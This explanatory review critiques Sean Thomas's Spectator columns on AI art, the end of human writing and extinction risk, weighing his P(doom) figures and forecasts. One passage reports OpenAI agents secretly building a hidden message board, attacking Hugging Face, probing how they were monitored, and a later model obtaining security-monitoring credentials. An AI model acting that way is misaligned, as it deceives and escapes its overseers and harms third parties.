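# Sean Thomas's columns on AI, superintelligence and the end of human writing

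## Who is Sean Thomas, and how alarmed is he about AI?

Sean Thomas (born 1963) is a British novelist and journalist who has written about artificial intelligence for The Spectator, a London weekly on politics and culture, since April 2022. He argues that superintelligent machines may destroy humanity, that software will replace most writers and artists, and that many other jobs and skills will follow. His trade is fiction and travel writing, and nothing in his published career suggests technical training in AI. In its online biography, the magazine describes him only as a bestselling author who tweets from @thomasknox.

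The handle comes from a pen name, Tom Knox, under which he writes thrillers about archaeology and religion. The first, *The Genesis Secret* (2009), is built around Göbekli Tepe, a Neolithic site in Turkey that he had visited as a reporter. As S. K. Tremayne he writes psychological thrillers. The best known, *The Ice Twins* (2015), follows a London couple who move to a remote Scottish island after losing one of their identical twins. It reached number one in paperback in Britain. He has also admitted to a third name, A. J. Molloy, under which he published an erotic novel that he now calls "quite silly". His journalism covers French food, the war in Ukraine and Turkish archaeology, and he likes subjects that are enormous and strange. In 2023, between columns on AI, he was writing about UFOs under the headline "something is up". That taste is relevant context when he calls a piece of software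 astonishing, as he often does.

Five terms recur in his writing. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video in response to a written request. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a capable human, though Thomas has defined it more strictly, as machines "as smart as the best of us". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, an article in Thomas's own magazine, The Spectator, calls it a "pseudo-scientific" way for some people to express how strongly they believe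 that a superintelligence will kill everyone.

### Two columns about pictures

He came to the subject through art. In *Can you tell which of these artworks was created by a computer?*, Thomas (2022) showed readers four abstract paintings in the style of Wassily Kandinsky and asked them to spot the fakes. Two were real. OpenAI's new image generator, Dall-e 2, had made the third, and a rival program, Elbo AI, had made the fourth. The piece also ran in Australia as *Art attack* (2022). Thomas said he had tried the puzzle on "quite a few people" and that about four in ten got it right. He concluded that computers had already passed a kind of artistic Turing test, meaning that people could not tell their work from Kandinsky's.

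The four-in-ten figure does not obviously support him. There are six ways to pick two pictures out of four, so someone who knew that two were fake and guessed blindly would pick both fakes one time in six. If "right" meant picking both, four in ten is much better than guessing, and some of his testers could see a difference. He did not say how many people he tested or how he scored them, so the test is weak evidence either way.

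His account of the technology was lively but contained one error. He described GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as "a galaxy-sized autocomplete machine", which is a fair description, and reported that most experts denied it was intelligent. He also wrote that someone had asked GPT-3 to draw a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog, and that it did, baffling its own programmers. The picture came from the first Dall-e, a separate version of the model that OpenAI had built to draw and had trained on pictures paired with captions.

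Thomas advised readers, "don't send your kids to art college". He thought Dall-e 2 would "possibly" destroy many of the jobs of illustrators, cartoonists, graphic designers and book-cover designers. He thought fine artists would survive because people will always want prestigious works by famous humans. He also expected trouble for auction houses once the software could forge physical paintings by 3D printing. He did not mention any danger to human life in the column.

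*I've seen the future of AI art*, written a few months later, describes several hours Thomas spent playing with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the British company Stability AI had released within the past week. He first asked for a newspaper-style illustration of a panda on a psychiatrist's couch. After half an hour, his best result was a pensive fox staring at a bearded man with three legs. So he stopped giving strict orders and treated the program as a gifted, drunken collaborator, with the sole aim of making something frightening. He settled on fake old photographs and tried one provocative word after another in his requests until one produced images that made him flinch.

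The headline ends with the words "and it's terrifying", but most of the column is cheerful. Thomas is a thriller writer who loves horror films, and the terror was largely what he had asked for. He "spent happy hours" getting it. His serious claim, near the end, is that the moment feels like a singularity for the visual arts, including film, and that it is "as scary as it is exciting" for artists. He also notes that the machine needed him, or some other human, to refine the requests.

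### How he works

That second column already shows much of his later method. He tries a tool himself and reports what happened, including any failures. In October 2023 he tested whether image software could do the work of a graphic designer or an illustrator. In early 2024 he made a song with a music generator, and the chorus stayed in his head for an hour. In May 2026, in *Is the end of writing finally upon us?*, he discussed a prize-winning short story that critics suspected a machine had written, and told The Spectator's readers that he had "used and written about these tools for years".

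Thomas judges AI writing as a professional writer. *Is AI the biggest Brexit benefit?* quotes four lines of a poem about neural networks that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in the style of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". He calls it sobering that a computer could write them, "especially if you are a professional writer". His work as a novelist helps him judge whether a paragraph would pass in a magazine, but he is no better placed than any other attentive layman to say whether a machine might escape its makers' control.

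For that larger question he relies on people inside the industry, and some of his sources are much better than others. In September 2026 he wrote about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and the AI industry with a warning. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, dated the warning to 8 September and reported that it drew over 150 million views in two days. Thomas added that Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment science at Anthropic (the work of keeping its models safe), had publicly sided with Coxon and estimated the chance of mass human extinction in the next ten years at above 10 per cent. Both are named sources with direct knowledge. Three years earlier, as Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, prepared to host an AI summit at Bletchley Park, Thomas had opened a column with "Jimmy Apples", an anonymous figure from what he called the darker recesses of Twitter and Reddit. His praise of Claude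 in 2024 also depends heavily on what unnamed users had said about it.

The last part of his method is extrapolation. In the Kandinsky column he reminded readers that Dall-e 3, 4 and 5 would soon arrive, "each superior to the last". He has reasoned this way ever since, arguing that a tool that is clumsy today was far clumsier a year ago, so readers should consider what it will be like next year. This works quite well for predicting better pictures and prose, but it cannot show what a much more capable machine would do to the people around it.

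### His tone from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Thomas worried about livelihoods, but he was also delighted. His columns became darker in 2023. In January he announced the end of his own profession in *AI is the end of writing*, and by the week of the Bletchley summit he was describing "the AI monster" as at the door. In December he asked whether people would come to worship AI, and remarked that the term "AI" had barely appeared outside the science pages five years earlier.

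Extinction becomes Thomas's main subject in early 2024. In *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, he states without qualification that an AI catastrophe, in almost any form, will come much faster than the worst of climate change and be vastly worse. He jokes about paperclips and about zoos where robots gawp at hairless apes, but he is serious about the claim itself.

About a month later, he published a column in praise of Claude. He compared it to "a kind of robot Mozart", admired its chemistry, languages and law, and retold a conversation in which it had seemed to fear deletion, though he allowed that Claude had probably learned such lines from science fiction and was "just rehashing" them. He also argued that Anthropic had kept Claude out of the European Union because of the bloc's technology laws, so Britons could use perhaps the best AI in the world thanks to Brexit. For most of the column he said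 that leaving was "arguably" or "perhaps" right, and he admitted that Anthropic had not explained itself, but he dropped the hedges in his last lines: "Turns out Brexit was right. Just ask Claude." The ending is playful, but his contempt for EU regulation is sincere, and so is his belief that access to the best AI would be crucial to future prosperity. The benefit did not last long, because Anthropic opened Claude to users in the EU that May.

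Also in May, The Spectator published *Sam Altman is not evil* (2024), Thomas's defence of OpenAI's chief executive. Thomas concedes much of the case against Altman. OpenAI had promised openness but now guarded its secrets. Senior safety staff had left, including Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Altman had also joked online about having achieved AGI and picked a needless fight with Scarlett Johansson over a voice that resembled hers. But Thomas argues that the company needed secrecy to survive and Microsoft's billions to do its research. In a deliberately comic appeal for sympathy, he adds that the billionaire's life, with its fear of assassination, did not sound like much fun.

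His treatment of safety is the weak point. He writes that it is hard to tell real safety problems from disgruntled employees and differing philosophies, but doesn't pursue the question. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI earlier that month and said publicly that safety had lost out to new products. Thomas had printed Leike's P(doom) of 10 to 90 per cent a few months before and found it frightening, so he had reason to ask why Leike left.

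Still, the favourable columns contradict the frightened one less than they seem to. In the P(doom) column, Thomas had argued that nobody could stop the development of AGI, because China or Russia would continue it in secret. If so, it makes sense to care who builds it, and he ends the Altman column by preferring Silicon Valley to Suzhou or St Petersburg. He also wasn't consistently apocalyptic that spring. He conceded that readers who yawned at his AI columns had been fair, up to a point. He also wrote that he had always dismissed the "Butlerian Jihad", the war of humans against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, as fanciful, though he had lately begun to wonder.

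By September 2026 Thomas was much less at ease, and he published three columns on the danger in about ten days. The first, The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), opens with a drone that chose its own target in Ukraine and killed three civilians. It compares London to how the city was in February 2020, when the pubs were open and a disaster was on its way. Coxon's resignation prompted the second, "Can we just stop AI?". The third followed an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) covered his appeal on 15 September.

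His attitude to restraining AI has changed most. In 2024 he mocked the EU's "meddlesome" laws and thought a halt was impossible. In 2026 he writes with approval of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding regulation and measures to stop anyone building superintelligence. He still hedges at times. When industry leaders called for a slowdown, he wrote that none of it "proves imminent superintelligence", and he raised the cynical explanation that OpenAI had just shelved its stock market flotation. Later that autumn, in a restaurant above Nice, he listened to an old friend who had once played top-level chess explain what humans might learn from playing alongside computers.

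### Other people's numbers

Thomas has used P(doom) in two columns without giving a figure of his own. In 2024 he printed eighteen estimates from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The lowest, under 0.01 per cent, came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the highest, over 99 per cent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thomas described all the contributors as "true experts in the AI field". Some are, but the list also includes the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the head of an American consumer protection agency and a popular blogger. Thomas noted that some contributors took doom to mean enslavement and many took it to mean extinction.

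Thomas then set aside the lowest figure, which was LeCun's. He wrote that LeCun had recently scoffed at the idea that companies were close to turning text into video, and that two days later OpenAI unveiled Sora, which did it. This is a fair criticism of LeCun's product forecasting, but it has little bearing on whether such products will kill anyone, and Thomas did not apply the same test to the other seventeen entries.

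The 2026 column has fewer numbers. Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 and 20 per cent, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers had a mean of 14.4 per cent and a median of 5. Thomas bases his main calculation on the median, the lowest of these figures, and argues that a one in twenty chance of losing everyone is worse than a near certainty of losing many people over decades. He is less careful when he remarks that climatologists have never put the chance of human extinction by 2040 at one in four, which implies that someone in AI has. Amodei's 25 per cent covers bad outcomes in general and, as Thomas quotes it, has no date. Thomas also writes that the AI experts' most optimistic figure is "probably scarier" than the climatologists' worst, but this holds only because he leaves out the LeCun estimate he had printed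 two years before.

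## Why does he think superintelligence could destroy humanity?

Thomas makes the argument across several columns. In *Will we worship the AI?* (December 2023), which is mostly about religion, he imagines how AI might develop over the next fifteen or twenty years. First, it does most tasks better and more cheaply than people do, and jobs disappear. Next, it succeeds in ways that nobody expected. He hopes for a cure for cancer or even for old age, but allows that the result might be terrible weapons instead. Finally, having learned to improve itself, AI becomes a superintelligence and acts for reasons that only it or another AI can understand. Humans watching it would be "like dogs trying to understand economics". Thomas expects them to worship it, because people are inclined to faith and this god would actually be present. He raises the danger from superintelligence only at the end, where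 the worshippers pray that it will not crush them from "spite, anger, or supreme indifference".

Thomas doesn't say why superintelligence would destroy humanity. His three stages end with people unable to understand the machine, but a machine nobody understands might do anything, including leave people alone. He needs another premise to get from there to extinction. If that premise is spite or anger, he would have to explain why a computer would feel either. Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about something closer to indifference. In a discussion with Phillips in The Spectator, he said that a smarter being need not, in principle, destroy us, but he fears that engineers who make a small mistake with a far smarter system won't get a second attempt. He said developers grow these systems more than they build them, and have no idea what goes on inside. A very powerful one might kill people as a side effect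 of doing something else.

Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky, explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why AI that behaves well today might not continue to. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and liking tasty food helped them do that in the environment where they evolved. Technology then greatly widened the small gap between what people liked and what helped them survive. "You don't get what you train for," he said. The analogy is only suggestive, since developers can test and retrain a model in ways that natural selection could not. But it gives a reason to expect harm, which Thomas's column lacks.

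### How soon?

Thomas argued for urgency in *Rishi Sunak is too late* (2023), published in The Spectator Australia in the week of the Bletchley Park summit, about eight weeks before the worship column. Much of his argument rests on claims by the anonymous "Jimmy Apples", who had hinted that he worked at OpenAI. On 4 March 2023, Apples correctly predicted that the company would release GPT-4 on the 14th, and he knew the code names of other models. In April he said AGI would arrive by 2025, and in September he said OpenAI had already achieved it internally. Sam Altman posted the same claim on Reddit, then said he was joking.

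The correct launch date suggests that Apples knew the company's schedule, but it is poor evidence that he had seen a machine equal to a human being. Thomas partly concedes this, writing that even if Apples were a complete fabrication he "speaks to a definite truth", that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two to ten years, with around 2027 or 2028 a popular guess. The 2025 forecast was wrong by the column's own definition of AGI, a computer that can do virtually any task as well as a person. The later forecasts could still prove right.

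### Eighteen estimates

In early 2024, Thomas printed PauseAI's list of estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. He also reported a consensus that AGI was five to ten years away, "if it is not here already".

| Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | Yann LeCun, Meta |
| 10% | Vitalik Buterin, founder of Ethereum |
| 10% | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer |
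| 15% | Lina Khan, US Federal Trade Commission |
| 10–20% | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher |
| 10–25% | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| 20% | Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer |
| 20–30% | Elon Musk |
| 5–50% | Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI |
| 30% | Mean of 44 AI safety researchers, 2021 |
| 33% | Scott Alexander, blogger |
| 35% | Eli Lifland, forecaster of AI risk |
| 50% | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy |
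| 10–90% | Jan Leike, then at OpenAI |
| 60% | Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI |
| 70% | Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI |
| Over 80% | Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety |
| Over 99% | Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Taking the midpoint of each range, the median estimate is about 29 per cent. Thomas spends a paragraph dismissing LeCun, without quoting what LeCun had said about video, but excluding him only raises the median to 30 per cent. Thomas's loose job descriptions also make little difference. He calls Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, an AI research company, and says the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with competition and consumer protection, monitors AI safety. But keeping LeCun and excluding Buterin, Khan and Alexander also gives a median of 30 per cent.

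The bigger problem is that all nine entries at 30 per cent or above come from people who research, fund or regularly write about the dangers of AI. They have thought about the question for longer than most, but many took it up because they already believed the danger was large. The 2023 survey that Thomas cites in his later column is a better guide to what AI researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and their median answer was 5 per cent, less than a fifth of the median on Thomas's list.

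Those researchers were estimating the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The people on the PauseAI list were not all answering the same question. Hinton's 10 per cent covers thirty years and assumes that nobody regulates AI. Christiano's figure rises to as much as 50 per cent if AI reaches human level. Most of the other estimates have no date or condition. Thomas said in 2026 that 5 per cent is frightening enough.

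Thomas considered fatalism as a reason so few people seemed worried, but he mainly blamed "basic ignorance" and normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual and so to underrate an unprecedented danger. He thought most people had no idea how close AGI was or what it might do. By the general election that summer, he was blaming politicians too. In *AI will change everything*, he compared the campaign to one held on the eve of a war that might "endanger humanity", with every candidate talking about something else.

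September 2026 provided a rough test of the two explanations. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), panic spread online after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. In *Will AI kill us all?*, Doyle (2026) thought perhaps the biggest surprise was how few people had known. If normalcy bias had been the main cause of the earlier calm, people should have stayed calm when they heard the odds. Many panicked within days, so ignorance probably explains more of it, though a week of alarm on social media doesn't show that people have changed their minds for good.

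### Climate change, a drone and a message board

Thomas's comparison with climate change in his September 2026 column for The Spectator depends on the survey's 5 per cent figure. His own figures allow a rough check. He cites the World Health Organisation's estimate that climate change will kill an extra quarter of a million people a year, which makes 25 million over a century. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people equals, on average, 400 million deaths, sixteen times as many. The WHO counts only some causes of death, but the true climate toll could be several times higher and still be below 400 million.

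By this calculation, AI is the worse threat for anyone who puts the chance of extinction this century above about 0.3 per cent. If LeCun's figure is right, climate change is far worse. Thomas's argument therefore doesn't need Amodei's 25 per cent, but it does need the 5 per cent to be a reasonable estimate, and he overstates what that estimate means. He writes of losing all humanity "very soon", but the researchers were considering the next hundred years, and some may have meant that humans would lose power, not that they would die.

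Thomas also asks why climate change gets more attention than the risk from AI. His evidence that it does is a count of newspaper stories, which he admits is unscientific. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, had made the same comparison in June using a better measure, the institutions built over forty years. Climate change has an international scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, and AI has nothing comparable. Thomas thinks the difference is that climate change fits a familiar story of sin, penance and redemption, and gives people small jobs to do, such as insulating a loft, which superintelligence does not.

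The column opens with a drone attack, which is weaker evidence for the danger of superintelligence than its prominence suggests. Russian operators sent the drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and an onboard Nvidia chip picked the final target, apparently some propane tanks. The attack is evidence that an army at war was willing to let software in an autonomous weapon make the last decision to kill. The fear about superintelligence is that a system will do something nobody wanted and nobody will be able to stop it. The drone's software was narrow and, as far as Thomas's account shows, did what its operators wanted.

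His other example fits that fear much better, because it involves software working against its makers' intentions and hiding from them. Thomas would have done better to begin with it. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company meant to keep separate from one another, found a piece of shared software and turned it into a secret message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and organised an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Some volunteered for what they called "permadeath" so that the rest could learn how the company was watching them. A later, smarter model found the abandoned board and, through it, credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Thomas reports that one investigator, Ajeya Cotra, thought this was more than halfway to a full takeover, though he doesn't explain what she was measuring. The agents were not superintelligent, and people discovered and investigated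 what they had done.

### What the insiders' warnings are worth

The next two columns start from testimony. In "Can we just stop AI?", Thomas is struck more by the response to Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic than by the departure itself. In a normal industry, Coxon's old employer might have called him a scaremonger, but Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Newport quotes Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

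That is remarkable, but it is an opinion. Coxon had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. In a TIME interview reproduced in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His three years in research made him well placed to judge the speed, but they do not settle the harder question of how a system much more capable than any he had worked on would behave.

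The column on Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown begins with how quickly his rivals agreed. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, Elon Musk endorsed it within the hour, and Sam Altman followed. Thomas called their agreement "the sound of something ominous", though he also mentioned the cynical explanation involving OpenAI's shelved flotation.

Other criticism went beyond cynicism about one flotation. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that most of the industry forecasters' predictions had been wrong and that working in AI makes people less reliable as commentators. Ball was not writing about Thomas, but the criticism weakens Thomas's case, which relies heavily on insiders. Thomas can hardly object to the principle, because he dismissed LeCun's estimate over one bad forecast. Still, if the experts' numbers are worthless,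 the risk is unknown, and Ball's point gives no reason to think it is small.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* accuses AI companies, mainly Anthropic, of warning of terrible dangers and then taking in tens of billions of dollars. Thomas claims the opposite in his climate column, where the people selling AI have "every commercial reason to say something soothing". But he knew better in 2023, when he noted in the Sunak column that talk of a secret AGI might be a clever way to raise OpenAI's value, and that if so it had worked. Unlike executives who still own large stakes, Coxon has a good answer to the charge. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares vested, because the company required six.

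### Would it really kill everyone?

Responding to Coxon and a parliamentary bill on superintelligence, Timandra Harkness wrote in UnHerd (2026) that humanity has survived plagues, famines, volcanoes, ice ages and nuclear bombs, and thought it unlikely that even a superintelligent AI could end all human life. She is right that humans are hard to wipe out, but a hostile superintelligence, unlike a volcano, might look for survivors and adapt to their defences. Harkness herself grants that AI now shows something like initiative, with no regard for law or morals.

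In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Gyges argues against people who think doom is inevitable. Gyges treats AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. Societies manage those dangers without banning the subject. Yudkowsky would answer that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody will be left to learn from this one. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would survive the first serious failure. They survived the Hugging Face attack and studied it, which supports Gyges so far, but the agents involved were not far smarter than the people investigating them.

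Some critics reject the premise. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI, not progress itself. spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026) mocks the prime minister for wanting to save the world from a killer AI that doesn't exist. Thomas never claimed that it did. He argues about what today's systems will turn into, and the absence of a superintelligence now is little evidence either way.

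Toby Young, a Conservative peer, objected to fears of AI doom in Thomas's own magazine. His column in The Spectator Australia criticised the documentary *Chasing Utopia*, along with Hinton and others who appear in it. Young argued that AI doom has replaced climate alarm for an educated elite with a taste for "secular millenarianism". The New World mocked the column in *AI isn’t a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young*. Thomas is open to Young's criticism because he explains concern about the climate in the same way and has imagined AI as a god. But people can enjoy believing something that is true, so neither man's psychological explanation is evidence of how large the danger is.

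### Can anyone stop it?

Thomas wrote in the Sunak column that AI was too tempting and powerful "to be slowed, let alone stopped". He compared Joe Biden's new executive order to an 1880 law rationing light bulbs, and expected China to overtake any country that held back.

By September 2026 he admired the progress of the campaign group ControlAI. Its three full-time policy advisers had persuaded 125 British signatories from different parties to back a statement calling for binding regulation. He did not explain in that column how the group's plan, *A Narrow Path*, would deal with secret work in China or Russia, which had been his main reason in 2024 for thinking a halt impossible.

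Other people have proposed ways to limit advanced AI. David Krueger, who helped to set up Britain's AI safety institute, wants enforceable international limits, with the United States and China chiefly responsible for them. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he suggests that the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Soares told The Spectator that states should back a treaty with military force. A commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, proposes that Britain begin by banning superintelligence within its borders, which might set an example but would not restrain anyone abroad.

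Political support for restricting AI has grown since Thomas first called the race unstoppable. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to pace development, and that Bernie Sanders and other legislators had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Harkness still calls prevention futile and would rather protect power grids and airports. But she gives little argument that prevention would fail, and governments could do both.

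Krueger's proposal is the most direct answer to Thomas's worry about secrecy. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a secret programme would be harder to run than Thomas assumed in 2024. Running one would become easier if researchers learned to train such models with much less hardware.

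## Why does he say AI will replace writers and artists, and how did readers respond?

Thomas predicted the end of his own profession a year before extinction became his main subject, and his forecast about writers is much easier to check. In *AI is the end of writing* (January 2023), he argued that machines would eventually do all writing, and do it better, because writing is an algorithm, a set of rules for solving the problem of how to convey information in words. Computers are good at algorithms, and with enough text to train on they can learn the rules of language. He allowed that most writing combines several sets of rules, such as those of story and verse, but he thought computers could learn these too.

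Thomas began with "Mary Had a Little Lamb", which follows rules of rhyme, metre, syntax and meaning. ChatGPT could already write such verse. He asked it for a funny poem that turned Prince Harry or Meghan into a cat, and he admired its rhyme of "Meghan" with "shenanigan", though he admitted he also got plenty of duller attempts. He put Gerard Manley Hopkins at the other extreme. Hopkins, a Victorian poet, borrowed from cynghanedd, a demanding Welsh system of repeated consonants and stresses. Thomas thought Hopkins also had private rules, such as avoiding cliché and making new comparisons. ChatGPT could not match Hopkins yet, but Thomas saw no reason why a successor should not. Thriller writers, of whom Thomas is one, also learn rules about villains, pace and when to reveal a secret, and he called Agatha Christie's *And Then There Were None* a mathematical puzzle.

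Thomas expected machines to take over academic essays and theses first, and said that fan fiction and self-published novels were "instantly doomed". Low-level journalism, marketing copy, and legal and technical writing would follow. High-level journalism, genre fiction, history, biography and screenplays would go next, until a computer could write something like *Ulysses*, "only better", from a one-line request.

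### Are the rules enough?

The rules Thomas lists are mostly tests for a finished line. A poet can use "avoid cliché" to reject a comparison, but has to find a good one some other way. Someone who knew all of Hopkins's rules would still have to think of comparing a skylark's song to a skein of thread unwinding.

James Machell, who helps run a science fiction magazine, has seen this gap in its submissions. In *AI isn't killing literature*, he grants that ChatGPT follows the rules of story structure well enough to beat most amateurs, and would place it in the middle of an undergraduate writing class. But he finds that it falls into cliché and does what readers expect when it should surprise them. His colleagues decided they didn't need to identify machine-written stories because they could reject them on quality alone. However, editors can only judge the machine-written stories they recognise,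 and a good one might have passed as human.

Thomas's argument also holds if writing isn't an algorithm. A large language model learns patterns from examples instead of working through a list of rules, and those include patterns that no critic has ever put into words. So he needs only the weaker claim that a model can learn to produce good writing from examples of it.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested something close to this in 2025. They had graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of fifty award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared the results without knowing which were human. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing (the odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete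 works, the experts preferred its writing on quality (1.87) and, far more strongly, on style (8.16). The extra training had removed habits that made the text recognisable as AI writing, such as the clichés Machell complained about.

The experiment is good evidence for Thomas on imitation. It is weaker evidence on novels, because a 90,000-word book is 200 times as long as the longest passages tested, and a novelist with a new voice has no complete works for an AI to copy. The human competitors were also imitating other authors, so the result doesn't show that a machine can equal the authors themselves.

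Ian Leslie, a British writer on psychology and culture, doubts that AI can replace novelists. In *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, he grants that literary novelists have habits a model could learn, and that much originality consists of combining old things in new ways. But he thinks imitation always loses something, so a model trained on Mozart produces Salieri at best. He also distinguishes puzzles, which more information solves, from mysteries, which it only deepens, such as what the green light meant to Gatsby. On this view, Thomas could be right that AI can match Agatha Christie but wrong that it can match *Ulysses*.

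Leslie's distinction between kinds of book is useful, but it doesn't obviously separate people from machines. Readers argue about Gatsby's green light partly because Fitzgerald never settled what it meant, and a model can also leave things unsettled. Choosing the right things to leave unsettled takes skill, and a model's skill might improve.

### The writers he thought might survive

Thomas made a few exceptions, all of which he called "seriously niche". Publishers might keep some famous human names to sell machine-written fiction. Memoir and travel writing might be safe because computers cannot go to war, get addicted or drink mojitos in the Maldives. People might also write a "resistance literature", worse than the machines' work but valued, like rough handmade pottery, because people made it.

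These exceptions weaken his argument more than he admits. A machine can already write a plausible memoir of addiction, but it can't have been an addict, so people who buy memoirs must want something besides the text. His pottery example shows the same about objects. If readers of ordinary novels care even moderately that a person wrote them, a machine could write better prose than every living novelist and still not replace them all. Thomas accepted this about painters in 2022, when he expected collectors to keep wanting works by famous humans. His argument about algorithms is about what machines can produce, and he gives no evidence that few readers would mind if a machine wrote their books.

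### From screenwriters to musicians

Over the next sixteen months Thomas extended the forecast to other trades. When American screenwriters went on strike on 2 May 2023, Thomas (2023), in *Writers will lose to AI*, noted that late-night television shows had shut down immediately and looked to military history for a comparison. He predicted, as the title says, that the writers would lose. They did better than that, at least at first. The contract that ended the strike in September stopped studios from counting AI text as a writer's literary material or forcing writers to use the software. It protected credit and pay, but it could not make studios commission more scripts.

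That October Thomas moved on to television news, in a column that grew out of his experiments with AI pictures while he was avoiding the reports from Israel and Gaza. In early 2024 he turned to musicians, and couldn't get a chorus with the line "You can't even hijack planes" out of his head. Soon afterwards, in *The person who edited this will soon be redundant*, he named editing as a job he thought AI could definitely take. He was answering readers who kept telling him to wake them when AI did something. He later wrote that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was a highly capable editor.

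By May, Thomas thought that nearly everyone in the arts was in danger. In *AI is coming for artists*, he wrote that he had found the music generator Suno listenable but lifeless, but that a newer one, Udio, moved him with a version of a traditional ballad. He told readers that "not a single thing about this is human", although the original ballad was made by people. He also admired a video made with Sora, which he thought would have cost half a million pounds to film. He imagined writers as the first recruits to a real Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune*, with musicians close behind. He pointed to the anger at an Apple advertisement in which a machine crushed pianos, guitars and paintings as a sign that the revolt might be starting.

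He also reported that three-quarters of the members of Hollywood's Art Directors Guild were out of work. This alarming figure is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because Hollywood had cut production after the 2023 strikes and OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until December 2024.

Surveys that ask artists and writers about AI directly are more useful. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 members in January 2024. A quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37 per cent said it had reduced their income. Translators, whom Thomas had left off his list, reported more damage than illustrators. In 2025 Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 British novelists, and 39 per cent said generative AI had already hurt their income. About half thought it would eventually replace their work entirely. People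 worried about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, and a novelist can't easily tell why sales have fallen. Even so, the answers suggest that some writers and artists have lost work and income to AI, though far less than would end their professions.

### Could Claude already write a great novel?

The boldest claim in the May 2024 column is that Claude 3, then Anthropic's newest model, was "probably capable of writing a great novel now". Thomas's main evidence was a pastiche of Philip Larkin about a Sunday night curry in a rainy northern town, which a friend had got Claude to write. He thought it could pass for a pleasant poem from an early Larkin collection, and concluded that Claude could write verse to the standard of one of the greatest English writers. However, he knew Claude had written the poem when he judged it, and he quoted only five lines. It is also much easier to write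 a plausible minor Larkin poem when Larkin's own work is there to imitate.

Thomas said Claude had got well beyond pastiche, giving him ideas and scenes for a thriller, eloquent literary criticism and inventive sexts. He said it had also analysed him better than any human had, after reading his unpublished memoir. He reasoned from these examples that it could probably write a great novel, asking "why not, if it can write all these other things". But the examples are all short, and a novelist has to control characters, plot and tone over hundreds of pages. Thomas also said in the same column that Claude wrote like a wordy teenager trying to impress unless the user refined the request carefully.

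He then suggested that Anthropic might have deliberately hobbled Claude so that it couldn't write a novel when asked directly. He offered no evidence for this, and it protects his guess from the obvious test of asking Claude for a novel and reading it. He also made a more testable prediction, that if Claude 4 did not write one, Gemini 2 or GPT-5 would. All three were out by August 2025. In May 2026 Thomas wrote that good AI prose still needed a talented human involved, so by his own account the prediction had failed.

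### What his critics said

In September 2026 Thomas recalled that his 2023 column had drawn a lot of scorn. Writers told him that human creation was unique, and technical people said that a mere hack could know nothing about AI, which was only a next-word predictor anyway. He doesn't name or quote any of them, so this is his account of what they said. Developers do train these models roughly that way, and Thomas had made the same point himself when he praised AI's gift for autocomplete, but it doesn't settle how good the models' writing will be.

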